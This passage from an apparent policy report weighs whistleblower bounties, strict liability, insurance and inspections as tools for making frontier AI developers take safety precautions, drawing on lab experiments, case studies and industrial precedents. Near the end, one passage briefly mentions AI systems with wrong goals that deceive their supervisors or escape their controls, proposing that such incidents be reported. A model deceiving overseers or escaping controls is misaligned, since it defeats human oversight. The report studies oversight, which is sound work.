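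Qui tam is therefore lawful for now, but its constitutionality is still contested. The appeals court sent Zafirov's case back to the district court to consider whether qui tam takes executive power from the President or interferes with his duty to see that the laws are carried out. Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* adds that similar arguments are before another appeals court and several Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the issue.

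A federal AI bounty modeled on Hanson's scheme would depend on how the Supreme Court rules on the federal qui tam provision. Awards for tips would not, because the agency brings the case itself. Article II does not restrict the states, so California could add a qui tam provision to SB 53 whatever the Court decides.

### What follows for rare catastrophes

All these programmes mostly police violations that happen often and leave evidence, such as false bills, forged logbooks and unlabelled products. No bounty statute has a record of preventing a rare catastrophe, and it would be hard to tell if one had. Berger and Lee could detect a fall in fraud because they had many companies to compare. There are only half a dozen frontier developers and there have been no previous disasters, so the figures would look the same whether a statute halved the risk or did nothing.

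Bounties are therefore best used to enforce duties that developers must meet long before any disaster. A statute based on the ship pollution law could require a developer to log each safety test and report each serious incident, and make it an offence to falsify or omit an entry. An engineer can photograph a log, and a court can compare it with the computer records without deciding how dangerous the model was. But a developer can keep honest records of bad tests, so someone still has to decide which tests are worth requiring.

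The fines would also have to be much larger. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the securities and vehicle programmes pay only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under their rules an informant would earn nothing for reporting a single violation. Without that threshold, a 30 percent award would be at most $300,000, one-eightieth of what Kim received. Many engineers at frontier companies could lose several times $300,000 by ending their careers there. The proposed chip-export awards avoid this problem because export penalties grow with the value of the sale.

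The agency would need the power and staff to act on a credible tip within days, well before anyone settled what the informant was owed. An award can still persuade someone to come forward even if it takes five years to arrive, but a warning is useless against a model already in service if the investigation takes that long. The SEC receives 26,000 tips a year, which suggests that finding the serious ones quickly would be a large part of the job.

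## Experiments and case studies on why insiders report

In an experiment, researchers can change the payment to informants and keep everything else the same, which Berger and Lee could not do with the SEC's awards. Researchers can also test for crowding out, in which a payment weakens someone's moral reasons for acting. An engineer who would have reported a skipped safety test out of duty might stay silent if her colleagues would think she was doing it for the money.

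### Rewards in the laboratory

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, ran an experiment with 505 participants at a German university. They divided the participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points. One member could change the split so that he and a second member had 120 points each and a third had 60. The fifth member did not see this happen but could punish it by deducting points if somebody told him, and whoever told him lost 6 points.

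With no incentive, 33 percent of those who knew about a switch were willing to report it. Telling them they were obliged to report, without a reward or fine, raised the share to 55 percent. A reward of 10 points raised it to 77 percent, and a reward of 50 points to 89 percent. With a fine for staying silent, the share was 91 percent at 10 points and 94 percent at 50 points.

Employees of AI companies often own shares, so they may gain when their employer cuts corners. In the experiment, 12 percent of participants who gained from the switch would report it without a reward, compared with 71 percent of those who lost. The small reward raised the share among those who gained to 44 percent, and the large one raised it to 78 percent. Among participants who neither gained nor lost, the small reward raised the share from 18 to 88 percent. An engineer with stock options may therefore need a larger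 reward than a colleague without them.

Fines for silence worked best, but Schmolke and Utikal doubt that they would in practice. An authority that needs informants because it can't detect the wrongdoing itself will rarely find out who knew about it and said nothing.

A second experiment, with 364 participants, varied whether the person with the power to punish had also gained from the switch. Punishers who had gained deducted about 8 points on average, while those who had lost deducted 73. Participants who had lost points seem to have expected this, since 76 percent of them would report to a punisher who had also lost, but only 41 percent would report to one who had gained. Staff at an AI company may likewise be less willing to report to its internal safety office if they believe the company profits from the conduct.

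*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used a setting more like a workplace. The experiment put 471 participants in California into firms of one manager and two employees, who first worked on shared tasks to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double the firm's fund, and the employees shared in the gain, at the expense of six people who played the public. Reporting the manager cost an employee 5 units of experimental money, and in half of the conditions it also earned a reward of 10.

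Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that the crime cost them money and whether they could send the informant a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, sends no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, can send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, sends no faces | 23% | 21% |
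| Public aware of the harm, can send faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. It had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but could not judge the informant. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may have displaced moral motives there, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each percentage comes from only 20 to 34 employees.

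A skipped safety test usually does no visible harm, so the first two rows are the closest to the AI case. Those results suggest paying informants and keeping their names private. When the public did not know about the harm, the possibility of being judged lowered reporting by about 15 percentage points.

Neither experiment shows that rewards prevent wrongdoing. Only about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law. Fewer did so when employees could earn rewards, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The stakes were also tiny, since the large reward in the German experiment was worth €2.50 and nobody in either experiment risked a career.

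### When payment backfires

Feldman and Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees, asking them to imagine discovering fraud at work under different legal rules. Respondents were more willing to report wrongs they considered serious. Those with strong reasons of their own to report gave similar answers whatever the legal rule, while those with weak reasons responded most to large rewards or to fines. In some cases, an offer of money made respondents less willing to report.

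The best incentive therefore depends on how serious employees think the misconduct is, and AI staff disagree about this more than most employees do. An engineer who fears a catastrophe may report a skipped test without being paid to. A reward is most useful for persuading a colleague who thinks such fears are exaggerated and may see the test as paperwork. The survey is weak evidence for how large the effect would be, because the differences between legal rules were small and respondents expected to behave better than other people.

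The strongest evidence of crowding out comes from a field experiment in Afghanistan. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 school employees by telephone whether their colleagues had been absent from work. He offered some employees money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some that the education ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees, and promised the others that it would not.

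When punishment was possible, offering a reward reduced the share of employees who reported a colleague's recent absence from 15 to 10 percent. When reports could not lead to punishment, the reward raised the share from 6 to 12 percent. Employees seemed willing to take money for information, but not for getting a colleague into trouble. In later interviews, 58 percent supported reporting without a reward, and 69 percent had reservations about paying for it.

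These schools were often in small, close communities, and each report named a particular colleague. A fine on an AI company mostly falls on its shareholders, so accepting part of it as a reward may seem less objectionable. Extinction Bounties, however, proposes fining individual researchers $1 million at a time, which is much closer to the situation in which Fiorin found that rewards backfire.

In the running example, 15 employees who each have a 1 percent chance of reporting give a detection probability of 14 percent, just below the 15 percent at which the developer takes its precaution. If a bounty doubled each employee's chance, detection would rise to 26 percent and the developer would take the precaution. If the bounty instead cut each employee's chance by a third, as one did in the Afghan schools, detection would fall to about 10 percent. The developer would still skip the precaution,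 as it does without a bounty, and the breach would be less likely to be detected.

### False reports and internal warnings

Protecting whistleblowers can attract false reports even without a reward. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might invent an accusation so that the company can't dismiss her. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) tested this in a laboratory and found that easily obtained protection led to more reports, both true and false. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence.

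Fiorin, however, found that monetary rewards did not make reports less accurate. Teachers who were missing during unannounced inspections were three times as likely as others to be reported. But judging whether a safety test was good enough is less clear-cut than checking whether a teacher is at school, and a reward could encourage an honest engineer to take the more pessimistic view.

Rewards may also lead employees to save their evidence for the authorities instead of warning their managers. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked American adults to imagine discovering that their employer sold cars with illegal emissions. Of those who would not have gone to the authorities unpaid, 73 percent said they would do so for $200,000. He then asked whether a reward could stop them from reporting internally, if doing so might end the misconduct and lose them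 the money. Among respondents whom a separate test classed as considerate of others, 61 percent said they would still always report internally, compared with 45 percent of the more self-interested.

A large minority might therefore delay an internal warning, which is dangerous if a model is about to be deployed. The SEC pays more to people who used their company's reporting system first, which is a sensible response.

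Surveys like Iwasaki's probably overstate how willing people will be to report. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared hypothetical and real decisions among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors influenced both, but employees underestimated how much retaliation would affect them. An engineer who tells a researcher that she would report for $200,000 may decide differently when she actually risks retaliation from her manager.

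Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that rewards benefiting others were no less effective than cash at motivating people to report. An employee of an AI developer who could direct her award to a charity might avoid appearing greedy, but the award would not replace her income if she lost her job.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Case studies can examine people who took real risks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) presents a dataset of 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields for each case, mainly from interviews and news reports. The cases cover 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and finance.

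At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, 33 percent had a grudge and 27 percent had a financial motive. Many had more than one motive. Money may have been the only motive in one case, Harry Markopolos, who exposed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. At least 90 percent were insiders. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it.

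Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in the famous cases Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent. The figures are ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear. At least four people received death threats. Only four are known to have sought anonymity, but famous cases are bound to include few people who kept their names secret.

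The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal channel that could have paid them. The high figure for moral motives also doesn't show that moral concern makes people more likely to report. Suppose 1,000 employees each know about some wrongdoing, and it troubles 870 of them morally but not the other 130. If 26 of the first group and 4 of the second speak up, 87 percent of the whistleblowers will have a moral motive, even though people in both groups were equally likely to speak up, at about 3 percent.

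To learn what leads insiders to speak up, researchers would have to compare whistleblowers with people who knew as much and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for information about silent colleagues but found too little to publish as data. They also included only successful whistleblowers, so their sample can't show whether unsuccessful ones had weaker evidence, worse protection or bad luck. The sample is most useful as a record of the harm people can suffer for speaking up.

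Beri and Baker still recommend awards for AI informants, relying partly on experiments and the SEC's programme. They suggest paying informants a larger share of the fines than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the fines are very large, because AI employees may be giving up unusually lucrative careers.

### What an AI employee stands to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, reportedly put about $1.7 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The table compares that sum with awards of 10 to 30 percent of each of several fines. The awards are hypothetical because none of the laws that set these fines pays informants. Each row assumes one violation and the maximum fine.

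| Fine | Amount | Award of 10 to 30 percent | Compared with $1.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | 6% to 18% |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | 18% to 53% |
| 3 percent of a $500 million turnover | $15 million | $1.5 million to $4.5 million | 88% to 265% |
| 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $60 million to $180 million | 35 to 106 times |

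The 3 percent rate is the European ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. California's heavier duties begin at a turnover of $500 million, and $20 billion is a round figure for a much larger developer. Even the largest award under the state laws would be well below what Kokotajlo reportedly risked. If the fine were based on a large developer's turnover, the smallest award would be many times that amount.

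An employee also has to consider the odds. Suppose an engineer with $1.7 million of equity thinks that reporting a breach gives her a 50 percent chance of losing it and a 20 percent chance of receiving an award. Her expected loss is $850,000, so the award would have to be $4.25 million to cover it. If awards are 30 percent of the fine, the fine would have to be about $14 million.

If the law barred the company from taking back her shares, and this cut her chance of losing them to one in ten, her expected loss would fall to $170,000. An award of $850,000 would then be enough, which is 30 percent of a fine of about $2.8 million. Protecting her equity therefore has the same effect as making the fine five times larger, and it costs the public almost nothing.

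But a ban on taking back shares can't stop a scandal from reducing their value or guarantee her another job in a small industry. If her report cut the company's value by a fifth, she would lose $340,000 even if nobody retaliated, and her colleagues would lose money too. A large award still helps with these losses, but it doesn't have to cover all of them for someone who already wants to speak, such as Kokotajlo, who took his risk with no prospect of an award.

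### Danger that breaks no law

When a company has broken no rule, there is no fine from which to pay an insider who reports a danger. For example, a developer might lawfully release a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. A government could pay for such warnings from public funds, but officials would then have to decide which lawful risks deserved a reward, with no court ruling to guide them.

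For these cases the evidence favours protection from retaliation. Three-quarters of the employees in Fiorin's study thought that reporting an absence might cause them problems, and they were about 8 percentage points less likely to report one than their colleagues. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so fear may not explain the whole gap. But fear of retaliation also discouraged at least 43 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, all of whom eventually spoke up, and it has presumably silenced many others. To be useful here, protection has to cover reasonable warnings about serious dangers even when the conduct is legal, as Grassley's bill would.

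Anonymity also helps, and Beri and Baker would let people submit tips through a lawyer or a secure website. It is less reliable when only 15 people know about a problem, since managers can often guess who talked. Legal protection therefore has to apply even after the company identifies the informant.

A duty to report could also help. In Schmolke and Utikal's first experiment, an instruction to report raised reporting by 22 percentage points without any payment or penalty. A statute could require the staff who test models for dangerous abilities to send certain results to a public agency, even if releasing the model would be legal. An engineer who sent them could then tell her colleagues that the law required it.

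Employees also need some reason to think a warning will achieve something. At least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their information. In Afghanistan, unpaid employees were more than twice as likely to report an absence when the ministry might act on it. Few employees are likely to risk their careers to warn an agency about a lawful but dangerous model if the agency has no power to delay the model's release.

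## Evidence from hazardous industries on liability and insurance

Whistleblowers can tell the authorities about a danger, but whether a company removes it depends partly on what the company expects to pay. There are several decades of evidence on this from chemical plants, oil wells and nuclear reactors. Economists have compared companies that face strict liability or must carry insurance with companies that don't. Most of the accidents they studied cost thousands or millions of dollars, far less than the harms people fear from frontier AI.

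### Strict liability and chemical spills

The federal Superfund law of 1980 imposes strict liability, which means companies must pay to clean up the worst toxic waste sites even if they were not negligent. Most states passed their own versions for less serious sites, and some required the state to prove negligence. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states with strict liability rose from 27 to 40.

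Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used differences in state liability rules to study chemical spills recorded in an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database. After allowing for the amount of industry in each state, they generally found 30 to 70 percent more spills under strict liability than under negligence.

States with many spills have more reason to adopt strict liability, so the rule probably didn't cause the extra spills. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, therefore tried to separate the law's effect from states' reasons for adopting it. They counted the people injured by spills at plants in each state over nine years, and their estimate of the law's effect depended on the method.

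| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with a similar state under negligence |
|---|---|
| Allow for industry, population and politics | More than twice as many |
| Allow for fixed differences between states | About 40 percent more |
| Model why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

The last estimate replaces the law itself with each state's predicted likelihood of adopting strict liability, based on its past spills, the size of its firms, its residents' education and other characteristics. The reversal is plausible, because states with more past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt the rule. But the result is fragile, since it swings from double to half between estimates. A few bad accidents also weigh heavily in the data, since the average was 13 injuries per state per year with a standard deviation of 54. A separate check on the strict-liability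 states alone suggests a smaller benefit, with injuries falling by about 10 percent for every five years the rule was in force.

Under negligence, a state with 1 percent more large plants had about 1.7 percent more injuries, and the number of small plants made no clear difference. Under strict liability, a state with 1 percent more small plants had about 1.2 percent more injuries, and the number of large plants made no clear difference. Large companies may have become more careful because they had more to lose. They may also have passed their most dangerous work to small companies, which can go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

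### Handing the danger to smaller firms

In 1973 Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make its pesticide Kepone. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32, according to Alberini and Austin, and it never paid. A court also fined Allied millions of dollars because it had illegally polluted the same river as Life Sciences.

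The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this pattern across American industry. They studied work that exposes employees to carcinogens, where an illness may appear decades later and a small firm can pay out its profits and dissolve before then. They found that unusually many small companies had entered the more hazardous industries, and in 1990 they estimated that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Other changes in those years may also have favoured small firms, including safety rules that exempted them.

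The spill data show much less growth in small firms, whose share of all manufacturing plants rose only from 67 to 70 percent between 1987 and 1995. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001), a revised version of the injury study, concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous. That would still leave the most dangerous work with the companies least able to pay for accidents.

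A Supreme Court decision provides better evidence. When a subsidiary goes bankrupt, its parent company normally owes nothing. But before 1998, some federal appeals courts made parents pay for toxic clean-ups if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had operated the polluting facility themselves. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where it didn't, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. The sample covers 6,953 parents.

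Over the next five years, the affected plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They did 15 to 17 percent less to make their production cleaner, for example by modifying equipment, but did not produce detectably more goods. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency. Pollution also rose mostly at companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility. Stock options do this because they gain value when the company succeeds but can't fall below zero.

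The effect is modest, perhaps because other environmental rules still applied. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy is associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, a much larger figure. But companies with many layers may also make products that are dirtier to make, so the court ruling provides more reliable evidence.

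Companies can also get rid of a liability by selling the asset that carries it. A disused oil well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater unless its owner plugs it, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Low-revenue wells were transferred especially often, and tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that, five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than those that had stayed with the same operator. Some of these sales are efficient, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well producing for longer. But selling also lets a rich company pass the cost of plugging to a buyer that may never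 pay it.

A frontier developer can't easily have a company worth $32 train its model, because training costs too much. It could more easily hold the model in a subsidiary with few assets, or leave the riskiest uses to small firms that build on its model. A liability statute for AI would therefore have to specify when a parent company or the original developer pays. The *Bestfoods* results suggest that companies would respond to that rule.

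### Making companies insure

Most underground fuel tanks belong to gas stations, and old tanks rust and leak into water supplies. Federal law requires owners to show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Many states set up public funds to help, and these usually charged owners about the same regardless of their tanks' condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the 1990s, and owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak.

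*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At the average clean-up cost of $125,000 given in the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, avoiding those leaks saved around $400 million. The insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can produce efficient precautions even when neither fines after an accident nor fines for ignoring safety rules do.

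Texas tried a similar approach in 2001, when it required oil and gas companies to buy bonds covering environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers considered each company's finances and safety record when setting the price. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the results using the state's records. As the judgment-proof model predicts, small companies broke fewer water protection rules after the change, while large ones, which could already pay for their damage, behaved much as before.

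The requirement also changed who drilled. In an early version of the estimates, about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, and the smaller companies that remained cut their oil production by about 4 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the firms with the worst environmental records were among those that left. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

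But the bonds were much too small to pay for the damage. A company with 99 wells could cover them all with a bond of $50,000, or about $500 per well. In fiscal year 2015, bonds from bankrupt companies paid for less than 16 percent of what Texas spent on plugging wells, according to Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a decade later the state still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners had gone bankrupt or disappeared, and that at least eight had burst with brine since October 2024. A small insurance requirement can keep out the worst operators and still leave the public paying for most of the damage.

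### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the worst accident a nuclear reactor could have, and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started, and in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065. Victims of an accident receive money from two layers:

- The operator must carry as much insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site.
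- If the harm exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. No reactor owes more than about $25 million in a single year.

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims for any damage above it.

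If an accident did $5 billion of harm to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would pay the remaining $4.5 billion over two years, at about $47 million per reactor. In a serious accident, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. However, the operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others. Friedman's plan for AI is stricter, since the developer at fault would normally have to spend everything it had before its rivals paid.

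The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant happened in 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped. Insurers quickly paid living expenses for families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The first layer of insurance was then $140 million, so the other operators paid nothing, and no accident since has reached the second layer.

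Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. The owner therefore lost far more from the damage to its own plant than it could legally have owed its neighbours. This gives reactor operators a strong reason to take care that has little to do with liability. An AI developer may have no such reason, because its data centres would be undamaged if a terrorist used its model to make a biological weapon.

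After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reactor operators set up an institute to examine one another's plants, and their mutual insurer came to use the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Friedman hopes AI developers would do the same if they shared liability. But in 1979 shared liability could cost a reactor owner at most $5 million per reactor, so the fear that another accident would close the whole industry was probably a stronger motive.

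### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the harm above it. The industry replies that taxpayers have never paid a claim for an accident at a commercial reactor, which is a weak argument because taxpayers can carry a risk for decades before it costs them anything. A better reply is that bankruptcy limits every company's liability in practice. The legal cap may therefore change little for a small utility, though it is worth more to a company rich enough to pay beyond it.

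The cap's value depends on the chance of an accident that the United States has never had. If such an accident would do $100 billion of harm above the cap, a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year means the cap saves each reactor's owner $100,000 a year in expected damages, while a one-in-10,000 chance raises the saving to $10 million. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the cap at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected the method and got about $2.3 million.

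Unlimited liability does not ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. At the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit but required them to carry only ¥120 billion of cover, then worth about $1.5 billion. Compensation for the disaster has since passed ¥10 trillion. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay that, so the government advanced the money and took control of the company.

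### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and opened an oil well into the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law required BP, which was in charge of the well, to pay all the costs of removing the oil. But the law capped BP's liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million unless BP had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule.

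BP promised within weeks to pay legitimate claims above the cap, and soon agreed to put $20 billion into a fund. By 2018 it estimated the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion. That figure includes clean-up costs and fines, which the cap did not apply to, but private claimants alone received well over $10 billion.

BP had good reasons to pay. It wanted to keep drilling in American waters, President Obama was publicly pressing it to pay, and the cap might not have protected it, because the cap does not apply in cases of gross negligence. A federal judge did find BP grossly negligent in 2014. BP also had the money, since it had made a profit of about $17 billion the year before the accident and raised tens of billions more by selling oil fields and other assets. A small driller would have gone bankrupt, so the statutory cap would hardly have mattered.

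The hypothetical developer has $100 billion of assets, so it could survive a disaster on this scale, and ordinary liability would give it a reason to prevent one. But liability didn't prevent the Gulf disaster. BP had little outside insurance for such an event and relied on its own insurance company, which would pay at most $700 million. So no outside insurer had tens of billions of dollars at stake and therefore a reason to scrutinize the well.

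### What insurers will cover for AI

Until recently, most ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so it was often unclear whether they covered the harm it caused. Some insurers have decided against covering it. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from AI for several kinds of liability policy. AIG and Great American also asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

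Other insurers see AI as a new market. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies in 2025 that cover legal claims against businesses whose AI tools perform badly, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and has advertised cover of up to $50 million. These products are meant mainly for businesses that use or sell AI tools. Their limits are suited to claims such as those over a chatbot that gives a customer false information, and are far below the losses a frontier model might cause.

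The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, five times the cover reported for OpenAI.

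OpenAI had also discussed setting up an insurer of its own, as BP had done. Such an insurer can put money aside for claims, but the money still comes from the developer. The insurer also has the same owners as the developer, so it is unlikely to demand precautions that they don't want.

Insurers are especially worried about many claims arriving together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused at once by a faulty AI agent. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that if thousands of businesses build on a few frontier models, a single flaw can affect all of them. Insurers can usually spread their risk by covering many unrelated companies, but that won't help if those companies all depend on the same model.

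### Can insurers act as regulators?

Weil and colleagues argue that insurers could make AI safer by tying premiums to safety standards and certification. Michigan's experience with insuring fuel tanks is strong evidence that this can work. An insurer also has advantages over a public agency, because it loses its own money when it misjudges a risk and can change its requirements without waiting for new legislation.

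Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argued the opposite in 2025. They find that insurers have mostly failed to improve their customers' defences against hackers, despite hopes since the late 1990s that they would. Insurers had little reliable data on which precautions worked, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers also relied heavily on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. A company that found one insurer too demanding could buy its policy from another.

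Insurance could make it harder to learn from a breach. Insurers often sent customers to specialist lawyers, who discouraged investigators from writing detailed reports in case the reports helped people suing the company. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI.

After ransomware attacks caused them heavy losses around 2020, cyber insurers raised their prices sharply, and many refused to cover companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. This strengthens the case for relying on insurers to regulate common AI harms, such as agents leaking customers' data. But the insurers became stricter only after paying a large number of claims. An AI catastrophe may be the first claim of its kind, in which case insurers would not have tightened their terms in time to help prevent it.

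The two industries differ largely in how well insurers can assess risk. Insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction, and thousands of earlier leaks show which tanks are most likely to leak. Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and determine its chance of causing a disaster. Competition would worsen this problem, because the insurer with the most optimistic estimate would offer the lowest premium. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore also have to set minimum standards for what insurers check and stop them from writing policies they could not honour.

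### From moderate accidents to catastrophes

Under strict liability, the $2 billion precaution in the running example is worth taking only if the developer has at least $400 billion to lose, because it cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. The table compares that threshold with the sums available in practice. The last column shows the most a company would spend on the precaution each year if it had only the listed sum to lose.

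| Money at stake | Amount | Share of $400 billion | Most it would spend on the precaution each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest advertised policy for AI agents described above | $50 million | 0.01% | $250,000 |
| Cover reported for OpenAI in 2025 | $300 million | 0.08% | $1.5 million |
| Largest policies Weil knew of in 2024 | $10 billion | 2.5% | $50 million |
| Both nuclear layers | $16 billion | 4% | $80 million |
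| BP's costs after Deepwater Horizon | $65 billion | 16% | $325 million |
| Needed in the example | $400 billion | 100% | $2 billion |

The developer would need an extra $300 billion of cover, a thousand times the amount reported for OpenAI. The worst case may also exceed the trillion dollars of harm in the example. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

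Strict liability and insurance can still do a good deal to reduce harm from AI accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars. There is little reason to expect insurance to cut the hypothetical developer's catastrophic risk by the same 20 percent that it cut Michigan's leaks, which would lower expected harm by $2 billion a year. The studies of spills, wells and tanks measured accidents that happen every year, and no study has measured how liability affects disasters that happen once in a generation.

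The causes of small and large accidents can also be quite different. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That record reflected care over falls and dropped tools, but it was a poor guide to whether the cement in the well would hold back the gas.

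An AI insurer could make a similar mistake. Weil and colleagues expect incompetent systems to cause harm less often as the technology improves, but think capable systems with the wrong goals may cause more. An insurer that based its premiums on past claims might lower them as the first kind of accident declined, just as the second kind was becoming more dangerous. It would do better to make developers report every case in which a model deceived its supervisors or escaped its controls, including those that hurt nobody and led to no claim.

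## Evidence on inspections and regulatory fines

An insurer can ask a developer to report close calls, but a public authority can compel the developer to report them, and can also inspect and fine it before anything goes wrong. There is good evidence that inspections and fines reduce ordinary accidents and pollution. There is much less evidence about their effect on disasters, and the authorities that oversee AI developers have only just begun work.

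### What an inspection achieves

California's workplace safety agency used to select some firms at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the agency picked with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it didn't pick. Because the selection was random, the inspections probably caused any later difference in injuries. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales.

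The same economists later studied a federal programme. It targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

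If inspections cut the hypothetical developer's catastrophic risk by 9 percent, society would gain $0.9 billion a year, enough to pay for a large agency. But an inspector at an AI company would know much less about which omissions matter than a factory inspector, who knows what a missing machine guard looks like and what injuries it causes.

### How a fine affects other firms

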